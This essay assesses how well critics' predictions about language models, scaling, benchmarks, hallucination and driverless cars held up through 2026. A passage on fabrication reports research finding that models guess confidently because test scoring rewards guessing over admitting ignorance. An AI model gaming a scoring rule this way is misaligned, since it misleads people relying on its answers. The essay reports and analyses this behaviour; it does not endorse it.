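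Language models have also passed a Turing Test, though an easier one than Collins wants. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), of the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Collins's version calls for highly skilled judges with much more time, so this result doesn't show whether a model could pass it.

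His first prediction joins three achievements with "and", so a machine has to manage all three to refute it. By his own account, machines have already managed one of them, fluency. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, says that learning from the internet "works brilliantly" for producing fluent English, and that language models come nearer to human socialisation than any earlier AI. But he also says that such a model "is not born into a society, it is born into a body of text", so machines became fluent without the membership of society that he had thought necessary. Whether they can also pass the severe Turing Test and reach full human-like intelligence without it is still open.

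Other people had guessed better about fluency. Baum recalls surveying specialists in general-purpose AI about ten years before his review. Most thought a machine could probably manage with text or voice alone, and Baum suspected they were right.

Collins now puts more weight on truthfulness and morals. ChatGPT gave him a list of six books he had supposedly written. One apparently did not exist, one had a wrong title and date, and two were altered versions of other people's titles. He argues that children learn what truth is in a small, trusting family, whereas a model reads everything on the internet at once. Developers then train the model on people's ratings of its answers, which he calls retrospective socialisation.

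An anonymous referee objected that the paper was out of date before publication, because a newer ChatGPT hadn't made the mistake about the books. Collins replied that a developer might simply have added a check against library lists, and that if the fix went deeper, the paper would still have drawn attention to the right problem. He added that outside critics are useful when they say engineers will "never" manage something, and that everyone learns when the critics turn out to be wrong. This is a reasonable way to provoke research, but it makes his "never" a poor guide to how likely he thinks an event is.

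In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne tried a new puzzle, similar to the altered Monty Hall problems that Thomas Haigh gave to ChatGPT. Survivors of an apocalypse play the game with a car in one box and goats in the other two. After the contestant picks a box, the host opens another that contains a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. In April 2025, all 20 models they tested recommended switching, which gives the best chance of winning the car. The ten people whose answers they kept all noticed that a survivor might prefer a goat, which provides milk and meat.

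The contrast is striking, but the comparison is somewhat loose. Collins and Thorne discarded four of the 14 human replies, including a bare "yes" and a bare "no", and several people got the odds wrong. In the prompt, the survivors also agree to play the Monty Hall game, where the prize is by convention the car.

Collins and Thorne expect models to handle the puzzle "in a year or two" if people publish and discuss it, because the answer will then be in the text that models learn from. They think this also explains an earlier case. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors in the Monty Hall game were made of glass, and it still advised switching. Later versions got this right, presumably because they had been trained on discussions of it. But Collins then made up his own version, with solid doors and goats that defecate on their way in, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins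 and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle". The result is especially hard to explain under their theory, because nobody had discussed his version online.

Collins and Thorne also make a much bolder claim, that language models fail as soon as someone asks a new kind of question that the written record doesn't cover. Research mathematics contradicts this, since the proof of an open problem is by definition not in the record. They do allow for machine discoveries in "hypernormal" sciences, where everyone agrees on the procedures and progress means solving set puzzles, and they might count mathematics as one. But a critic has to say which fields are hypernormal before machines succeed in them, and their only example is molecular biology.

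### Marcus's prompts and Alexander's bet

In January 2020, Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 had completed absurdly, and concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. GPT-3 came out a few months later and did better, so in August he and Davis published a new list of failures. In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander reran most of the first list and some of the second on a newer version of GPT-3.

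| Prompt, shortened | Original answer | Newer GPT-3 | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | Five trophies (GPT-2) | Three | Right |
| Someone who grew up in Hamburg speaks fluent... | English (GPT-2) | German | Right |
| Keys left in a pub are now... | In a tower in England (GPT-2) | In my purse | Wrong |
| You drink cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it | You die (GPT-3) | You sip it to check the taste | Right |
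| A lawyer has stained trousers and a clean swimsuit | Wears the swimsuit to court (GPT-3) | Wears it, with excuses ready | Half |

The newer model got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strict the marking is, and 4.5 of the six GPT-3 prompts. Alexander marked the answers himself and was hoping for a particular result, so the exact scores don't deserve much trust. He also tried a similar question alongside each original, in case OpenAI had patched Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign that it had.

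Marcus replied that larger models were better at matching patterns but still had no model of the world. He offered his own bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis free access to GPT-4, they would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Scott Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed. Marcus would very likely have won, since GPT-4 made many such errors after its release in 2023. But he would have earned little credit for winning, because Alexander had made the same forecast.

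Alexander did make a bet about image generation. He had written that OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, muddled its instructions, but that slightly better models would soon stop doing so. A reader called Vitor thought this was naive, because following such instructions would require a real internal model of the world. They bet $100 on five prompts, including one for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, the best available system could get every detail right in at least one of ten attempts for at least three of the prompts.

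Alexander claimed victory after three months, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected that several details were wrong and that the pictures showed robots where the prompts had asked for people, and he withdrew the claim. In July 2025 he announced that he had won, this time with the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o. This was a clear win on terms that both sides had agreed in advance, which is rare in these arguments. It does not quite establish the claim in his post's title, "AI Size Solves Flubs", because GPT-4o produced images by a different method from DALL-E 2, and the terms of the bet did not mention size.

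Marcus kept publishing examples of model failures. In early 2025 he asked the free version of ChatGPT for a table of US states, and it left some out. A model that OpenAI had trained to reason step by step and was selling for $20 a month listed all fifty. His example therefore didn't show that language models couldn't do the task, which would have required testing the best one available.

### Whether a corrected error counts

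Marcus and Collins both answer that fixing the examples leaves the underlying defect in place, and Collins calls the fixes Band-aids. Alexander partly agrees. He writes that an old chatbot patched to stop saying hello in the middle of a conversation would still be nothing like a human mind.

But critics can't offer a failure as evidence of a defect and then treat a later success as irrelevant. Let *D* be the claim that the model has the defect. The rules of probability require that

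**P(D) = P(D | fails) × P(fails) + P(D | passes) × P(passes)**

Suppose a critic gives *D* a 50% probability, thinks the model is equally likely to pass or fail, and would raise that probability to 80% after a failure. The critic must then lower it to 20% after a pass. A critic who would stay at 50% after a pass should also stay at 50% after a failure, and has no reason to publish the list.

The critics are right that a pass means less once the question is famous. A model may have read the answer, so it could pass and still have the defect the question was meant to expose. The remedy is to write new questions and keep them private. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in 2024 with about a thousand school arithmetic problems, matched to a well-known public set. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly learned the public ones. The strongest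 models did about equally well on both, so their improvement was not just due to leaked answers.

Good evidence also supports the critics. Later that year, researchers at Apple added an irrelevant remark to similar problems, and the scores of every model they tested fell, in some cases by more than half. Collins and Thorne call the same weakness "overshadowing", in which a model misses a change in the wording of a familiar problem because the original is so common in the training text. In one of their examples, someone puts a dead cat in a box with a radioactive isotope. When asked for the chance that the cat was alive a day later, GPT-4o answered 50%.

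Critics can still claim that language models make mistakes no attentive person would make, and that nobody can list them all in advance. *More problems of large language models* (2026), a follow-up to Collins's 2024 paper, sorts these mistakes into 13 kinds. But critics can no longer treat any particular task as a limit on what the models can do. The claim that there will always be some odd failure is much weaker than the claim that a model can't add three and five, and it would still be true of a system that did most intellectual work better than people do.

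Scott Alexander doubts that a language model's odd mistakes show that it lacks a mental faculty. He asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions, and she scored 73%, compared with GPT-3's 63%. One child doesn't prove much, but nobody would conclude from her errors that she lacked a faculty she would need as an adult.

### Reward, tools and the definition of a language model

The other main reply is that today's models, which are trained with rewards and use tools, differ in kind from the ones the critics were discussing. Bender and Koller's original argument excluded systems trained on tasks beyond predicting text, and they wrote that a learner might acquire some meaning from data that connect words to something else. A model rewarded when its program runs correctly has that kind of connection.

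This is a fair defence of the general thesis, and it wasn't invented afterwards. It doesn't defend the prediction about the sum, because GPT-3 did its additions before OpenAI added any of this training. The defence also makes the thesis much less useful as a warning about AI. If the limit applies only to systems trained purely on text, and further training can remove it, the thesis has little bearing on the products that companies sell.

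Bender and Koller conceded that one possible result in translation would seem to contradict their conclusion. Some programs learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without matched sentences, and these might become as accurate as ordinary translation programs. Bender and Koller then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. By that reasoning, a machine's success at any task can be taken to show that the task doesn't require understanding, so their thesis about meaning survives but no longer predicts what machines will do.

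This reply helps Collins less. Today's models developed through many improvements to the neural networks he was writing about in 2018, and he had said that incremental progress from there would not be enough. He could argue that training on human ratings gives models a small, first exposure to life in society, but that would mean incremental progress has begun to do what his second prediction ruled out.

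In their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis urged developers to combine deep learning with older techniques that use explicit rules and facts. A language model that calls a calculator or a proof checker is roughly such a combination, so Marcus can claim some credit for it. But it falls short of the large built-in store of common sense that he and Davis had in mind, and the Olympiad models of 2025 worked without tools.

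The reply also weakens the case for scale, because it means that more than size had changed. Even the newer GPT-3 that Alexander tested had extra training in following instructions. He had been fairly cautious in his own forecasts. In 2022 he gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model built on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, but only a 40% chance that human-level AI would arrive with no more than a minimal further change of approach.

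## Predictions that progress would stall

A critic can lose every argument about particular tasks and still be right that progress is about to slow down. People who predicted a slowdown often ran three claims together:

- Shrinking returns: pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, will yield less and less.
- A plateau: deep learning as a whole will stop producing much better systems.
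- Scale is not enough: scaling will never by itself produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as capable as a person at nearly everything.

Pretraining can stall while another kind of training keeps improving the models, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI from 2023 to 2025.

### What the critics wrote, from 2018 to 2025

Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", which he said he had anticipated in 2012. Nine of the ten limits he listed have "thus far" in their headings, so he was mostly describing the networks of the day. He also quoted François Chollet, then at Google, who thought that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory" in 2016 and 2017. Marcus claimed more firmly that deep learning would need other techniques alongside it to reach AGI.

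Marcus considered systems that learn from video by predicting the next frame, without human labels. He thought the approach was useful but would not solve the problems he had listed. That judgment looks different now, because language models learn in much the same way, by predicting words instead of frames. OpenAI released the first GPT five months after his paper.

Marcus was more specific about scaling in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), where he wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's size, data and computing power to how well it predicts text. Marcus objected that these were only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's Law arguably had. He added that even if they held, they measured word prediction, which he did not think amounted to comprehension. He cited research from DeepMind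 and elsewhere in which models larger than GPT-3 did little better on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

The reaction was scornful. In Fortune (2025), Marcus recalled Sam Altman asking for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", and in June 2024 Elon Musk was still sharing a meme about the wall. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and most people thought it was much better than GPT-3.

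Later that June, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI Scaling Myths*, subtitled "Scaling will run out. The question is when." They argued in the introduction (reprinted in New Savanna's *Problems with so-called AI scaling laws*, 2024) that people had misunderstood what research showed about the predictability of scaling. They also saw signs that developers had already reached the limit of high-quality training data, and they saw strong industry pressure towards smaller models.

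The industry's own expectations changed in late 2024. That November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in December that, until those reports, the industry had mostly expected scaling to continue for the foreseeable future. In January, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were about to write laws on the assumption that AI would advance through bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods.

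OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation, and many reviewers were disappointed. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would follow if AI didn't get much better than this.

### Pretraining

"Diminishing returns" is a slippery phrase here, because the enthusiasts' own formula contains them. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, found that a model's loss *L*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls with computing power *C* roughly as

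**L ∝ C^(−0.05)**

In Kaplan's formula, a tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. So a critic who predicted only that each further improvement would take more computing power was agreeing with Kaplan. To disagree, the critic had to predict that the loss would stop following the formula, or that lower loss would stop making models more capable.

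Outsiders could hardly check this until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Show the model the first three words and look up the probability that it gave to "chocolate". Do the same for every token (a word or a piece of one), take the natural logarithm of each probability, average them and drop the minus sign:

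**L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ**

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship OpenAI released in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761. These losses correspond to a rise in the typical probability given to the correct next token, from 37% to 40% to 47%.

The timing of the fall in loss matters more than its total size. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten. At the earlier pace, OpenAI would have needed six and a half years to get from GPT-4o's 0.904 to Astra's 0.761. If computing power had grown by the same factor every year, Kaplan's formula would have predicted slightly smaller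 gains each year, not larger ones.

The same record contains the critics' best evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5, the model that Orion became, was much larger and only got down to 0.876. Reporters in late 2024 had described OpenAI's situation accurately, and so had the reviewers who sensed that GPT-5 was not a great leap like earlier ones.

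It is less clear that the critics had identified a fundamental limit on progress. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and got two years of research gains at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. On this account, the slowdown was partly due to one company's bad luck or bad engineering.

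Anthropic's figures fit that account fairly well. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), two weeks after OpenAI published its own. Anthropic's losses fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, stayed there for two more models, then fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and 0.225 for an internal model in November. (Anthropic used different text, so the levels aren't comparable with OpenAI's.) The losses fell by about 0.027 a year in the early period and 0.043 a year from April 2026, which is a speed-up but a much milder one.

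Some doubts about the measurements remain. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Newer models also train on more code, which could make them look better on a test made of code. However, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured freely downloadable models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, and found that the choice of text made little difference to the relationship between loss and ability. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the graph could hide some progress during the supposedly flat years if it doesn't correct for this change.

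The prediction of shrinking returns therefore came true at OpenAI for 2024 and 2025, but failed in 2026 if it was meant to last. It was premature in March 2022. Marcus thought the limits might already have been reached, but the next step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, was the largest in OpenAI's series until 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to grade. Their subtitle gives no date, so it can't be proven wrong. Their remark about data was reasonable, but the loss kept falling despite whatever limit they saw. Their forecast about size was good. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer, and Kaplan credits better algorithms for most of the growth in ability. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's graph redrawn with computing power on the horizontal axis, which would show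 how much of the gain came from scale, but OpenAI hasn't published that version.

### Deep learning as a whole

Disappointment with GPT-5 was a poor predictor of progress over the next year. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. In the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform*, one writer concluded from a single new measurement that the faster progress some people expected had not held up. Another replied that this compared models from different companies, and that OpenAI's own models had gone from a horizon of 92 minutes with o3 to 137 minutes with GPT-5. OpenAI released those two models four months apart, so the horizon was doubling about every six and a half months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that both models were one to three months ahead of METR's older trend,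 in which horizons doubled every seven months.

A reviewer in August 2025 was probably comparing GPT-5 with o3, or with what people had hoped GPT-5 would be. It was an enormous improvement over GPT-3.5, which had a time horizon of 36 seconds.

By the end of the year Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, discusses this figure. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's updated estimate was that the time horizons of recent models doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly tenfold a year.

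Benchmark scores rose as quickly. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that most people find manageable. Chollet, whom Marcus had quoted on diminishing returns, helped create it, and he and colleagues reported o3's score in May 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* consists of expert questions across many subjects, and Phan and colleagues published its first scores in January 2025. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests whether a model can figure out an unfamiliar interactive environment. ARC Prize verified Astra's later scores on both ARC-AGI benchmarks, and Anthropic reported the later score on *Humanity's Last Exam*.

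| Test | Early score | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (best model, January 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3%, standard set-up (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

Developers target famous tests, and the two exam scores are not fully comparable because the later model could use tools. Open problems in mathematics are better evidence because they have no existing answers to leak. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. In October, with no human input, an internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. OpenAI's AI had also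 refuted it. In November mathematicians and AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis.

The general measures show no plateau either. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, o3 scores 149 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. That is a gain of 27 points in 19 months, or about 17 a year, close to the research group Epoch AI's trend of 16.6 a year for the best models. Cotra and Denain's sharp break in pretraining loss does not appear in this index, and METR's researchers do not yet know why. One suggestion is that models also differ in how well they use long answers, which the loss doesn't capture. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports fast progress that is also getting harder to measure. METR found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as it was from March 2024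 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that METR saw no strong diminishing returns.

So the predicted plateau did not happen. The size of a critic's error depends on how confidently they worded the prediction. Suppose the prediction is that the best systems at the end of 2026 will not be much better than those of March 2022. Reading Marcus's "may well" as 60% gives a squared error of 0.36. His title has no hedge, and reading it as 90% gives 0.81. Someone who gave the plateau a 10% chance gets 0.01. Magazine editors often write the titles, but Marcus has defended this one for years.

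### Scale and general intelligence

Marcus now describes the essay differently. He told Communications of the ACM that it "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". In the same interview he said he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in the 2022 essay. The phrase is much older, and Marcus's own 2018 paper opens with Chollet's remark applying it to vision and speech, so perhaps he meant that he was the first to apply it to language models.

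The description is half right. Marcus did argue in 2022 that deep learning would be only a small part of trustworthy AI, and he had argued for other techniques in 2018. But the claim that we "may already be running into scaling limits" is about the rate of progress, and a reader of Marcus's newsletter pointed out to him that GPT-4 followed about a year later. In *Two years later*, Marcus answered this sort of objection by saying he would raise the same concerns again, because progress in some directions is not progress in all.

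Taken by itself, the claim that scale is not enough has held up. The clearest evidence is in Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 extensively with reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and both learned to reason at length before answering. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to the same 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5, the closest thing to a test of scale alone, scored 10 points above GPT-4o and 12 below o3. Scores rose from 130 to 140.5 across Anthropic's three Sonnet models with the same loss.

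After that the companies stopped relying on scale alone, so nobody knows where it would have led. This makes Marcus's claim harder to disprove than it looks. Developers always change something besides size, and he can attribute any success to that change. AGI also has no agreed definition, so the claim may never be disproved. It was still informative when he made it. Narayanan and Kapoor called the opposite view popular in 2024, and investors who believed that bigger models would be enough would have learned something from him.

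### Whether hybrid systems vindicate Marcus

Much of the progress since 2024 came from reward training, longer reasoning and tools. Marcus counts these as the combination of methods he had recommended all along, which is a better argument than changing the subject to AGI. In July 2025 he wrote that the latest systems had "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI", a phrase that You On AI Field Guide's *Gary Marcus* repeats. Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

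There is strong evidence that something besides pretraining mattered. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast, and notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Ivanov estimated the share of progress that came from outside pretraining, using 19 open models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 index points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models, so about half of the progress came from outside pretraining. He doesn't know whether this is also true of the leading companies' models.

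Marcus made the recommendation in advance, and he deserves real credit for it as far as tools are concerned. In the 2022 essay he defined symbol manipulation as using symbols to represent information and processing them with something like algebra, logic or a computer program. He cited a 2021 contest to play the dungeon game NetHack, in which a purely symbolic program outscored the best deep learning entry by three to one. He counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go player, as a hybrid because it combined a neural network with an old-fashioned search through possible moves. He also noted that symbols lend themselves to formal verification. A language model that writes and runs a program fits his definition of symbol manipulation, and so does one that submits its proof to a proof checker, as the systems behind the autumn's mathematics did.

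Marcus can't now count reward training as the ingredient deep learning was missing, because he treated it as part of deep learning in his 2018 paper. He used DeepMind's Atari player, which learned from rewards, as an example of how shallow deep learning was. Similar systems had mastered Breakout and then failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly.

It is harder to say whether longer reasoning makes a model a hybrid. A model that writes out its steps is manipulating symbols in some sense, but a neural network still chooses every word, and no separate program applies rules. GPT-3 could also write out steps, so by that standard it was arguably a hybrid too, but in 2022 Marcus cited it as a typical failure of deep learning.

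One result from Epoch AI seems to favour him. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. It did not on the fourth, which was built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. But Epoch suggests that developers hadn't aimed their reward training at such conditions, which would explain the result just as well.

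The word "accidentally" is a significant concession, because Marcus expected researchers to reach better AI by giving up their attachment to deep learning and building explicit knowledge into their systems. Instead, they improved AI mostly by training neural networks more intensively, and the networks learned to use the symbolic tools that programmers already had. Reading Marcus in 2022 could have led someone to give a language model a calculator and a proof checker, which would have worked well, but also to greatly underestimate how capable AI would be in 2026.

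## Predictions that AI would stay unreliable and fail in use

A model can improve quickly and still be too unreliable to use. METR's time horizons describe tasks that a model completes half the time, a success rate too low for many uses. Small error rates also add up over a long job. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, it will get through a hundred steps without an error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Predictions of failure in use therefore depended on models continuing to do much worse at work than in demonstrations, not on progress stalling.

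### Stochastic parrots and made-up answers

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without any reference to meaning. Their warning is mostly about readers. People who talk to each other constantly guess at what the other person believes and intends, and they do the same with text that nobody meant. Fluent text therefore gets more trust than it has earned. Bender and colleagues expected several harms to follow:

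- Models would repeat and amplify the prejudices in their training text.
- People who didn't care about truth would use models to produce text in bulk, such as term papers, social media posts and extremist propaganda.
- Fluent mistranslations would mislead readers who could not check the original. Israeli police had already arrested a Palestinian man after software turned the "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them" in Hebrew.
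- Models would leak personal information from their training data, and larger models would leak more easily.

All of this has happened. Students now commonly hand in machine-written essays. In 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to reveal people's contact details by asking it to repeat one word forever. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that language models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English. But these were fairly safe predictions, since a single case is enough to confirm a risk, and the arrest had taken place before the paper appeared. Bender and colleagues did not predict how often these harms would occur, which would have been much harder to get right.

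"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" discussed the environmental harm of large language models first, and quoted an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. David Patterson and colleagues at Google later calculated that the estimate was about 88 times too high. The general worry has held up better than the estimate, because AI companies have since built data centres that emit far more than 284 tonnes.

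Bender and colleagues wrote little about chatbots making up facts, the failure that people now associate with their paper's title. They reprinted a GPT-3 answer that falsely described the leader of Russia's Wagner mercenary group as a member of parliament, but used it to illustrate how coherent the text was. Still, their theory implies that fabrication should persist, because a system with no reference to meaning has nothing to keep its output true. Widder and Hicks explicitly predicted this in 2024, writing that no clear fix existed.

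Chatbots still give wrong answers. In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on how to vote in the US midterm elections. NPR reported that 14% of October's answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Claude. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website.

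A chatbot that gives an outdated deadline may have copied it from an old web page, which is not quite fabrication. NPR's figures also don't show how often a search engine or a busy election office would have got the same questions wrong. But 14% is still a bad result, because official websites publish the answers and an error can keep someone from voting.

The claim that no fix exists was too strong. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, argued that models guess partly because their tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure therefore expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance. Suppose that a wrong answer costs *c* points. Guessing then pays only if the probability *p* of being right satisfies

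**p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)**

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and declining scores zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. OpenAI compared two of its small models on a test of obscure facts. The older one, o4-mini, answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one declined to answer about half the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. So developers can prevent a large share of wrong answers, but the model will refuse to answer more often.

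As of December 2026, models still make things up, as critics predicted. They have nevertheless been useful for serious work, contrary to what people often infer from that prediction. An error matters less when someone can easily catch it. A proof checker rejects a bad proof in seconds, and a programmer can run the tests, but a voter who gets a wrong deadline from a chatbot may not find out until they reach the polling station. This partly explains how the same generation of models could settle famous mathematical problems and get voting rules wrong.

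### Driverless cars

Meredith Broussard, a data journalist, called one chapter of *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018) "This Car Won't Drive Itself". Peter Norton, a historian of the car, made a broader case in *Autonorama* (2021). Lewyn (2021), in *Book Review*, summarised his argument as being that autonomous vehicles "may be neither feasible nor desirable". Island Press's catalogue puts his argument more firmly, saying that driverless cars "cannot be" the safe, sustainable and inclusive solution that companies promise. Norton's claims about feasibility, safety and sustainability need to be judged separately.

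Driverless cars were already feasible in one place when Norton's book came out. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. A sceptic could fairly reply that Phoenix has wide roads and little rain, and for several years afterwards the sceptics seemed to be right. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in 2024. Executives had missed a string of launch dates, and Rodney Brooks's sceptical predictions, which included dates, looked sensible.

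By September 2026 Waymo ran a driverless service in 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, though others count 13 metropolitan areas. In October Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could download its app and hail a ride. Later that month it was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

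The best count of trips comes from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reports that Bloomberg tried to estimate the fleet in each city, but Waymo keeps those numbers secret, so any national total is a guess. Whatever the national total, the California rides refute the claim that driverless cars are not feasible.

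*Review of Peter Norton's Autonorama* notes that the carmakers' slogan promised "zero crashes". Norton's safety claim is right by that standard, because Waymo's cars still crash, but they do well compared with human drivers. In a peer-reviewed analysis published in 2025, Waymo's researchers examined 56.7 million miles driven without a person at the wheel. They found about 80% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had on similar roads, and about 85% fewer with a suspected serious injury.

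The company did this analysis itself, though it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file. The data also covered too few miles to show much about deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.26 per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause less than one death over that distance. The cars also make some odd mistakes, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Even so, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), two of whom are known for debunking AI products, call self-driving cars "safer than humans" without qualification in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.

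Norton's argument about congestion has held up better. Hubbard reports that nearly half the miles Waymo's cars now drive in California carry no passenger. If someone leaves a car at home and takes a robotaxi ten miles, the robotaxi may drive almost twenty. Taxis with human drivers also cruise empty, so the empty miles matter most if robotaxis replace private cars, buses or walking. Ride counts don't measure what passengers would have done otherwise. Norton also argued that the promise of driverless cars distracts people from better ways of getting around. Waymo's performance on the road can't settle that claim, because even a robotaxi that works perfectly could be such a distraction.

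### Radiologists, Watson and sepsis

The best-known forecast about AI in medicine came from an enthusiast, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning. He told a Toronto conference in autumn 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

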